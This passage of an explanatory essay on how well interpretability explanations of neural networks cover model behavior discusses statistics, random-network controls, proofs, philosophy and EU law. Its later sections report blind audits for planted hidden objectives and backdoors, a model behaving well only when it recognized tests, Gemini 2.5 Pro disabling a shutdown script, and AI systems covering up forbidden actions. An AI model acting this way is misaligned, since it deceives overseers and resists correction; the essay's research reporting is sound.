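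Factual knowledge illustrates the difficulty in a real model. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented related concepts, so a reader could tell what the fact was about. But a neuron for Texas and another for capital cities don't amount to knowing that the capital of Texas is Austin. That knowledge depends on how the model combines them with everything else it computes.

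Sometimes a combination of neurons is a better unit to explain than a single neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. However, Cammarata argues that architectural changes after AlexNet made the deep layers of image networks much more interpretable.

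Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a reason why neurons might each represent a single feature even if other parts of a transformer do not. The vectors that pass between layers have to carry information from many neurons in relatively few dimensions, so they need to compress it much more than the neurons do. If MLP neurons also packed several features together, interference would create too much noise. If this is right, an analyst could read each neuron separately but would still have to untangle the vectors that connect them.

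Like transcoders, neuron descriptions also leave out attention. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" doesn't explain how the network located the state's name many words back in the text or why it moved that information to the current token.

Sarkar adds that complete knowledge of a system's elements may not be enough to predict how the system will behave. Newton's laws describe the forces between three bodies exactly, but they give no general formula for the bodies' future positions, so physicists have to calculate the positions step by step. The analogy needs care, because anyone with a model's weights can likewise run it to get the output. But they have no way to reach that output in few enough steps for a person to follow.

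Someone who has only the neuron descriptions can't run the model. In Sarkar's other example, engineers predict much of a fluid's behavior from equations that ignore its individual particles. A network might similarly have a useful description in terms of larger units, and a catalogue of neurons wouldn't reveal that description, however accurate its entries were. To test how much the catalogue explains, researchers could give people the descriptions of a model's active neurons, but not the prompt, and ask them to predict the next token. Goodfire's tests involve the easier task of predicting when individual neurons fire and how much each one matters.

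## How coverage is measured

A demanding test of an explanation would be to predict the model's next token from a list of its active neurons. Most published tests are easier. Agreement rates, $R^2$, loss recovered and the ablation tests for circuits are all averages over a sample of inputs, so how well they apply to other inputs depends on the sample's size and source.

### Agreement on fresh inputs

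Suppose an analyst compares an explanation with the model on $n$ random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%. That may satisfy a bank with a few thousand applicants a year, but a model that handles a billion queries could still differ from its explanation a million times. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a disagreement. The inputs also have to be new, because an analyst who finds a disagreement, repairs the explanation and reruns the same 3,000 inputs will get a perfect score even if the explanation still fails on other inputs.

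An overall agreement rate doesn't show where the disagreements are. The one-split tree agrees with the lending model on 90% of applicants: all of those without a flag and none of those with one. Even a perfect overall score is weak evidence about small groups. A random sample of 3,000 applicants includes about 300 with a flag, so the bound on their disagreement rate is 1%. But it includes only about three applicants of a type that makes up one in 1,000, and three agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 63%.

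The analyst can fix this by sampling each group separately, but checking many groups makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in 50 bounds at once, the analyst needs 99.9% confidence in each, which raises each bound from $3/n$ to $6.9/n$.

A bound also carries over to a new population only if the test could have included the same inputs. If no input is more than $w$ times as common in the new population as in the tested one, the disagreement rate is at most $w$ times as high. When the share of flagged applicants rises from 10% to 40%, $w$ is 4 and a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.4%. Results on deliberately shifted data can't supply a bound for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, but they can reveal failures that the main score misses, as they did for the simplified bracket-matching networks.

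### Checking what people conclude from examples

Many explanations don't predict outputs, so an agreement rate doesn't apply to them. Shapley values give each word of a review a score, for example, and readers generalize from the few reviews they have looked at. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measure how good such generalizations are. They write each one as a rule with a condition $a$, which picks out certain words, and a range $b$, in which those words' scores should fall. For a random word $u$ with score $e(u)$, the rule has

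$$\text{coverage}=P\big(a(u)\big),\qquad \text{validity}=P\big(e(u)\in b\mid a(u)\big),\qquad \text{sharpness}\approx 1-P\big(e(u)\in b\big).$$

Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often the rule is right about those words. Sharpness is high when few words overall have scores in the range the rule predicts, which makes a correct prediction informative.

In one positive film review, the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48. A reader might conclude that more positive words, such as "flawless", score between 0.48 and 1. This rule has a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. To be right about 90% of the time, the rule needs a range of −0.01 to 1. That lowers its sharpness to 28.6%, because a word chosen at random would fall in this range 71.4% of the time. The reader can safely conclude only that strongly positive words rarely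 count noticeably against a positive verdict.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who generalize from one, ten or 30 explained reviews. With ten reviews, only one of the combinations they tried produced a rule with a validity above 80%. Generalizations guided by prior beliefs did badly because the beliefs were often wrong. For example, most people would expect words like "the" and "of" to have almost no effect, but 36% of these words' scores were outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05. The researchers think this is because the classifier treats ungrammatical text as more negative, and hiding these words makes a sentence ungrammatical. If so, the finding is partly a product of the masking, since real reviews usually include these words.

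Choosing reviews with SP-LIME's selection method included a wider range of words but generally lowered validity, because it underrepresented common words. Writing a separate rule for every word seen in 30 reviews did better, but it required more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges. The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 reviews. On 1,910 other reviews, these rules covered every word with 89.4% validity. Random scores would have fallen within the predicted ranges about 74% of the time, so even these rules are crude. A rule that every score lies between −1 and 1 would have perfect coverage and validity but no sharpness.

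Results differed between subgroups on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A word that appears in both questions should have about the same score in each. For this to hold 90% of the time, the margin had to be 0.07 for pairs the model classified as different and 0.18 for pairs it classified as equivalent.

ExSum compares the rules with SHAP or LIME scores, not with the model itself. If those scores misrepresent the model, a set of rules can do well on all three measures and still describe it incorrectly.

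### Predicting the model from its explanation

People are poor judges of how well they understand a model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual predictions, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants became less confident that they understood the whole model when the researchers tested their understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, which also leads people to think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

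*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations. The study used small decision trees that predict heart disease, so a complete account of each model was available. Participants saw either the path that led to one patient's prediction or all the rules for high risk, with a note of which one applied. They then marked the features they thought were important in the model. The table gives the averages for the 49 participants in the analysis, on scales from 0 to 1.

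| Explanation | Self-rated understanding | Error in marking features |
|---|---|---|
| Local, easy | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Local, hard | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Global, easy | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Global, hard | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The differences in self-rated understanding between local and global explanations were not statistically significant, but the differences in error were. The explanation with the highest rating also led to the most errors.

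This doesn't show that people learn less from global explanations, because the correct answer was every feature in the tree after a global explanation but only the features on the path after a local one. Someone who read a global explanation and marked only the features in the patient's own rule would have made errors. Wording also caused errors. About half or more of the participants left out a feature when it appeared in a phrase such as "even if not a heavy smoker".

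Participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, but they never had to predict its behavior. In the lending model, someone who reads the explanation "high income and no flag, so approve" can name both relevant features and still not know what the model would decide for a flagged applicant with a low income.

A more direct test is to have people predict the model's outputs on new cases, with and without the explanation. The comparison is essential because anyone who assumes that lenders prefer high earners will correctly predict 90% of the lending model's decisions without any explanation. Testing only flagged applicants, for whom that assumption always fails, would reveal more. Zhou and colleagues cite several experiments on whether explanations help people with such tasks, including one by Hase and Bansal in 2020, and describe the results as mostly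 negative.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that explain their own outputs. They test whether a reader of the explanation can predict what the model would write for a related input. The explanations helped readers predict news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

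For internal parts, researchers usually replace the human reader with a language model, which can take thousands of tests. *NeuronScope* uses the same kind of correlation score as the GPT-4 catalogue of 2023. The descriptions in *NeuronScope* allow for several meanings per neuron and score significantly higher than those written in a single pass. Part of any such score may come from what the predicting model already knows about language, and giving it another neuron's description would show how much. A description that passes this check may still describe something the network never learned.

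### Random networks as controls

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so its features shouldn't look like evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the original and randomized models and had a Llama model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. The Llama model then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the feature described.

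For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed both networks' activity about equally well. A third version kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Its scores were close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

One likely reason is that the structure comes from the text. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever the word "umbrella" occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it and Llama can describe it correctly. A correct description therefore isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

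The features did differ in entropy, which Heap and colleagues used to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, where features should be more abstract, but stayed low in random networks because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is weak evidence, though, because it also occurred when every token had a new random vector. The usual scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and an earlier study of chess models found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

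*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for heatmaps, circuits and other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. About ten of 200 unrelated measurements will pass a 5% significance test by luck. The paper reproduces the error with a randomized language model and 300 sentences from film reviews, where several directions in the model's activity appear to track whether a sentence is positive.

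Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of these findings but not of others. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activity can predict sentiment better than chance, since the activity still carries information about the words. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomized ones instead of with chance. If the analyst repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks and $b$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the usual significance level for such a test is

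$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. Analysts can also randomize a single block of the network to test whether a result depends on what that block learned. Some of these controls take no more compute than one run of the model.

An explanation can pass such a test and still have rivals that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an explanation $e$ by its average error over a set of questions about the model:

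$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(M),S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(M)$ is the true answer for the model $M$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. When a network has backups like those in GPT-2's name circuit, different sets of parts can have the same error if the only question is whether each set is sufficient. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Asking fewer questions never helps to tell explanations apart, because an explanation that answers every question correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.

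### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The second team can't simply find what it expected, and its answer can be checked against the known behavior.

Anthropic ran such an audit for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. With only four teams, this result is compatible with true success rates from about 19% to 99%. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't isolate what the internal explanations contributed.

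AI agents can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's agents found the same hidden objective in about 13% of single investigations, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents their natural language autoencoders. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the training data. Noqta, a technology site, reports that they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for the baselines.

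These figures come from very few hidden behaviors. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, has 56 models but only 14 different behaviors, such as excessive deference to users. Tools that did well in separate tests often did not make the investigating agent more successful. Internal explanations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Models that learned it from written documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

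In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look for hidden behaviors by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of their models had backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up traits from another model's outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors without an additional dictionary or labeled examples. The comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behavior, which may not exist if the behavior arose during the model's original training.

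Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only queries the model could easily miss this, since the answers may be the same whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this change to the model's activations makes it write text resembling the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes these traces, so auditors who rely on them might do much worse on behaviors that arise in normal training.

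A detection rate is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, which requires testing some models with nothing planted in them. GPT-6 Astra's audits of clinical models, for example, also reported some problems that weren't there. Even perfect scores on both would apply only to the kinds of behavior that someone thought to plant.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every input in a stated domain, including untested ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. In its main example, a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP has to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

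Running the network on all $64^4$ = 16,777,216 inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averages about 99.9% across the trained networks. This is a proof of that accuracy, but it is long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. For each input, the network is right if the largest number gets the highest score. The network's weights determine how strongly each number attracts attention and how copying it affects each score. The proof can therefore divide the inputs into groups and check only the worst case in each. If the correct answer has the highest score in that case, it has the highest score for every input in the group.

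The number of steps in one proof of this kind grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens instead of the fourth power. For 64 tokens, the cube is $64^3 = 262{,}144$, while the fourth power is about 16.8 million. The proof still guarantees an accuracy of about 98%. Shorter proofs replace the network's weight matrices with simpler ones and allow for the largest effect the discarded parts could have. The best of these guarantees about 83%, and the shortest guarantee less than 50%. The networks' actual accuracy is unchanged, and the guarantees are lower because the proofs have to allow for errors that don't happen.

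A proof about a network's performance can measure how much an explanation has captured. In an ordinary circuit test, the analyst can set the unexplained parts to their averages and see whether the network still works. A proof has to assume that those parts take their most damaging values, unless the analyst checks them case by case, which makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on performance.

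The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Each one might have little effect on real inputs, but a short proof has to assume they all push the output in the same harmful direction. This worst-case error grows with depth. If each of 30 layers has an unexplained error of size $\varepsilon$ and also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the worst-case total is about $164\varepsilon$.

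Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how an MLP adds numbers on a clock-like scale, then uses the explanation to bound the MLP's output without checking every combination of inputs and neurons. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have only 14,400 possible inputs. A proof based on their explanation ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations for the same task had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound.

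A language model would require far more. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Even if the number of checks in a proof grew only with the cube of the vocabulary size, a single attention head would need over 100 trillion. Language models also lack a rule that gives the right answer for every input, so researchers would first have to decide what to prove.

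### Scoring accuracy and length together

Proofs reward explanations that are both short and accurate. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a score that treats these as two parts of one description length. If $M$ is what the model does and $I$ is the explanation,

$$L(M)=\underbrace{L(I)}_{\text{complexity}}+\underbrace{L(M\mid I)}_{\text{cost of corrections}}.$$

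The first term is the length of the explanation in bits. The second is the additional information someone would need to correct the explanation's errors, which is the paper's measure of faithfulness.

As a rough example, suppose the lending model has 20 yes-or-no features. Choosing a feature takes 4.3 bits and each answer takes one bit, so the one-split tree takes about 6 bits and the exact tree about 17. If the one-split tree makes 100 errors among 1,000 applicants, listing them takes about 464 more bits. Its total is then about 470 bits, so the exact tree is a much better explanation. If it makes two errors among 20 applicants, listing them takes only about 8 bits. Its total is then about 14 bits, which makes it slightly better than the exact tree. The best explanation therefore depends on how much of the model's behavior it has to account for.

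Gauderis and colleagues don't simply minimize the total. They look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a limit that the user chooses, which prevents a very short explanation from making up for serious mistakes. They also apply the limit to each component separately. The description of every component $f$ has to be detailed enough to reconstruct what it does:

$$d\big(f,\hat f\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

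where $\hat f$ is the reconstruction and $d$ measures the difference. This rules out labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every component and useless for rebuilding any of them. The user can measure the difference on ordinary data or on data from interventions, so the score still depends on a choice of inputs.

The paper argues that explanations meeting this condition also recover the whole model's behavior. That follows if every reconstruction is exact. If each may be wrong by $\varepsilon$, the errors can accumulate from layer to layer, as they do in the proofs, so the analyst also has to check the complete explanation.

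Complexity is harder to measure than error because it depends on the reader. A patient might need a page of explanation for a term that a cardiologist understands at once. Gauderis and colleagues therefore replace the length of the human explanation with a measure computed from the model's structure. A program can reduce this measure by rearranging the model into simpler parts without changing its outputs. The researchers prove that this leads to shorter explanations under certain assumptions about how people describe the parts. Experiments with people would be needed to test whether readers then find the model easier to predict.

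## Whether an explanation has to cover everything

Anyone who scores explanations by length and accuracy still has to decide how much error to allow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that when a decision affects someone's freedom, health or money, even a small error in the explanation is too much. On this view, people should not use opaque models for such decisions.

### Rudin's argument

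Rudin's 2019 argument has roughly these steps:

1. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same function as the model. The lender could use it to make the decisions and discard the original.
2. Any simpler explanation therefore disagrees with the model somewhere.
3. People who receive an explanation usually can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones, so they can't rely on it or on the model behind it.
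4. For many high-stakes decisions, a model that people can read is about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. Lenders, courts and hospitals should therefore use readable models from the start.

To illustrate the third step, Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. The one-split tree for the lending model is an explanation of this kind.

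The second step needs the same qualification as Rao's proof, because a large network may compute something as simple as the lending rule, which a short explanation can match exactly. But that gives the lender no reason to keep the network, since it could make its decisions with the four-leaf tree instead. A short explanation is therefore either wrong somewhere or able to replace the model. An outside auditor can't replace the lender's model, but would still find the exact tree useful.

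The first two steps also apply only to explanations of the whole model. The local rule "high income and no flag, so approve" is shorter than the lending model and correct for every applicant it covers, who make up 45% of the total. Local explanations are often inaccurate in practice, but that is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from their being short.

The fourth step is also empirical. Rudin's best-known example is predicting re-arrest, where a list of three conditions about age, sex and previous offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Opaque networks are still clearly more accurate at recognizing images and translating text. Training a network to be more readable can also take a lot of compute, as it did for the weight-sparse transformers. For a task that needs a language model, Rudin's conclusion may leave only a choice between using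 an opaque model and not using a model at all.

### False models that still explain

Babic and colleagues made a similar objection in 2021, calling the understanding people get from surrogates "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates compute a different function from the model and get some outputs wrong, but denies that this prevents people from understanding the model. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false.

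One example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV=nRT,$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. For a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 liters at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both. If the same gas is squeezed into half a liter, the law's answer is 25% higher. Even so, a student who learns the law understands something true about why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

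Fleisher's other example is further from reality. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. To explain how this could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but leaving out chance and sexual reproduction makes it easier to see that sharing benefits bats in the long run.

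In Fleisher's view, LIME's linear models work in much the same way. They are simple enough to read, and a weight of zero marks a feature as unimportant. They also focus on small changes to the input, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The comparison between a surrogate and the gas law is weakest where it depends on what the reader already knows. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and nobody who uses it believes that molecules never attract each other. Someone reading a surrogate has no such knowledge. With equal weights, for example, LIME scored both income and the flag at zero, and a reader could easily conclude that neither feature matters to the model.

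Fleisher acknowledges that current methods often disagree about which features matter and that adversaries can fool some of them. Fleisher claims only that a surrogate can in principle provide understanding. That seems right, but whoever supplies a surrogate still has to find out where it fails and tell the reader.

### Which omissions are harmless

The one-split tree predicts that the lending model approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. The tree leaves out the flag, and whether that matters depends on who is using the tree.

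The omission is harmless for a manager who wants to know how many loans to expect. The model approves the 45% of applicants who have high incomes and no flag, and the 5% who have low incomes and a flag. The tree also predicts approval for 50%, because its two kinds of error cancel out. If the same number of flags all belonged to low earners, the model would approve 60% and the tree would still predict 50%.

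An unflagged applicant with a low income also loses nothing. The tree gives the right reason for the refusal and correctly shows that a higher income would have led to approval. A flagged applicant with a high income gets no explanation for the refusal, because the tree predicts approval. A flagged low earner who got a loan might conclude from the tree that a pay rise would make the next application safer, when it would lead to a refusal.

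A regulator who wants to know whether the lender uses the flag would get the wrong answer from the tree, despite its 90% agreement with the model. Adding or removing the flag reverses the decision for every applicant.

These differences fit Fleisher's account of understanding, in which people understand a decision if they can use information about what would have changed it. Fleisher adds a stricter condition for explanations meant to justify a decision to the person it affects. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, low income must have led to that refusal. A surrogate that is right about most applicants doesn't meet this condition for the others.

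### Explanatory depth

Stefan Buijsman (2022), who also draws on the philosophy of science, proposes in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* a way to compare explanations that are all incomplete. It builds on James Woodward's theory, in which explaining something means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. To explain why a model $b$ gave a certain output for the input $x_1$, an analyst needs a general rule $G$ such that

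$$G(x_1)\approx b(x_1),\qquad G(x_2)\approx b(x_2),\qquad b(x_1)\neq b(x_2)$$

for at least one other input $x_2$. The rule has to be right about the actual case and about at least one case with a different outcome. Explanations that correctly answer more of these what-if questions are deeper.

For example, the lending model approved a loan for a high earner with no flag. Three changes to the application are possible: a low income, a flag, or both. The table compares four possible explanations.

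| Explanation | What-if questions answered correctly | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| "With a low income, you would have been refused" | 1 of 3 | No, it has no general rule |
| "High income and no flag, so approve" | 0 of 3 | No, it covers only approvals |
| One-split tree | 1 of 3 | Yes, barely |
| Four-leaf tree | 3 of 3 | Yes |

The one-split tree has 90% fidelity across all applicants but answers only one of this applicant's three questions correctly. Fidelity gives little weight to rare cases, while this way of counting depth weights every question equally. The second explanation in the table, a rule of the kind Anchors produces, is always correct for the applicants it covers but makes no prediction for anyone else.

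Buijsman requires a general rule because a statement about a single changed case can be true and still explain very little. One image classifier labeled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labeled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who learns only that a red shovel would have fixed the label has to guess whether the classifier responds to yellow things in general, yellow things of a certain shape, or something else.

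A 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, using a system that advised on insulin doses, partly supports this. Participants who saw two example cases for each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the deciding factor, but not at predicting what the system would do next. The researchers suspected that the rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision.

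Depth also depends on the terms an explanation uses. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecks at red things" is a better explanation than "it pecks at scarlet things", because it also holds for crimson cards. But a more general explanation isn't always better. If the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food or tickles its chin, "it pecks when it sees red, is offered food or is tickled" covers more cases but explains the peck at the scarlet card less well, because food and tickling played no part in it.

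A table listing the model's output for every possible input would answer every what-if question about the model. It would still be a poor explanation by this standard, because it is as specific as possible and applies to only one model. Buijsman also favors explanations that apply to several models. For example, a classifier learned to recognize a fish called the tench partly by detecting human fingers, because most of its training photographs showed anglers holding their catch. "The network learned a coincidence in its training data" explains this error and many others in unrelated models, though it is too vague to predict most of their outputs.

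Buijsman suggests that a smaller tree can be more explanatory than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. But there is no set rule for weighing accuracy against breadth, and an explanation could correctly answer many what-if questions that nobody would ask while getting the one that matters wrong. Someone has to decide which questions count, based on what the explanation is for.

### One decision or every input

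A person who contests a loan refusal needs to know why the model rejected their application and what would have changed the result. An error in the explanation of someone else's loan decision is irrelevant unless the complaint is about unequal treatment.

Someone who wants to rule out a hidden behavior needs a claim about all inputs. Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no features does something harmful whenever ten of them have particular values. That happens on 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.1%. An explanation that is exact only on the other 99.9% would not reveal the behavior. But a partial explanation can be enough to find a hidden behavior if it happens to include the relevant part, as in the blind audits.

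An explanation can rule out one behavior without covering everything the model does. The one-sentence claim "The decision never depends on the applicant's religion", if true, covers every input, though it leaves almost everything else about the model unexplained. Such a claim is difficult to establish because tests on a sample can't exclude rare exceptions, and researchers have so far managed compact proofs only for small networks.

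### What European law requires

European law mainly requires explanations of single decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 study, legal experts judged global explanations unsuited to individuals' rights under the GDPR. Their judgment is plausible for any model larger than the lending example, because someone who receives an account of the whole model still has to work out which part applies to them.

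In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people must be told about automated decisions made using their data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

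An explanation can therefore fail the legal test because it is complete. The Court's suggestion resembles Buijsman's what-if questions but doesn't require a general rule. An inaccurate surrogate could also fail the test. If the lender used the one-split tree to explain a refusal to a flagged high earner, it would not be giving the principles it actually applied.

The EU's AI Act covers single decisions and whole systems in separate articles, neither of which requires an account of everything the system computes. Under Article 86, if an organization uses a high-risk system, such as one that checks creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organization for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organizations using them can interpret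 the outputs, and to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks.

Under the Act, adopted in 2024, both articles were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the design requirements for uses such as credit checks until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to explain how the models work internally.

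### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

For several years, leading laboratories had a much more ambitious goal than any of these laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared it to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. The error left by sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for ablated parts, which makes experimental results hard to interpret. Networks designed to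 be readable look too expensive to compete with the best models.

The team now picks a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", a smaller task with a clear result. It tries the simplest methods first. One reason for this approach is its experience with sparse autoencoders. Its researchers spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few learned features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

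Their main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The original score of zero was therefore misleading, but 8% may not be the true rate either, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

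In the team's other example, which didn't involve the model's internals, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is a good explanation by Buijsman's standard, because it identifies a change that reverses the outcome. But a model that resists shutdown whenever its instructions are ambiguous would also have complied with the clarified prompt.

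In his introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. The team is more cautious in its post, describing full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and accepting that it might succeed with more time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It has since shifted toward work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of detail.

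Some of the reasons are new. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers won't be able to rely on the method that Google DeepMind's team used to study Gemini's resistance to shutdown. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to each incident. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behavior.

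Both teams still study the inside of models, and this work is becoming more urgent as written reasoning gets harder to monitor. But they no longer prioritize explaining all of a model before using what they know about part of it.

### The case for continuing

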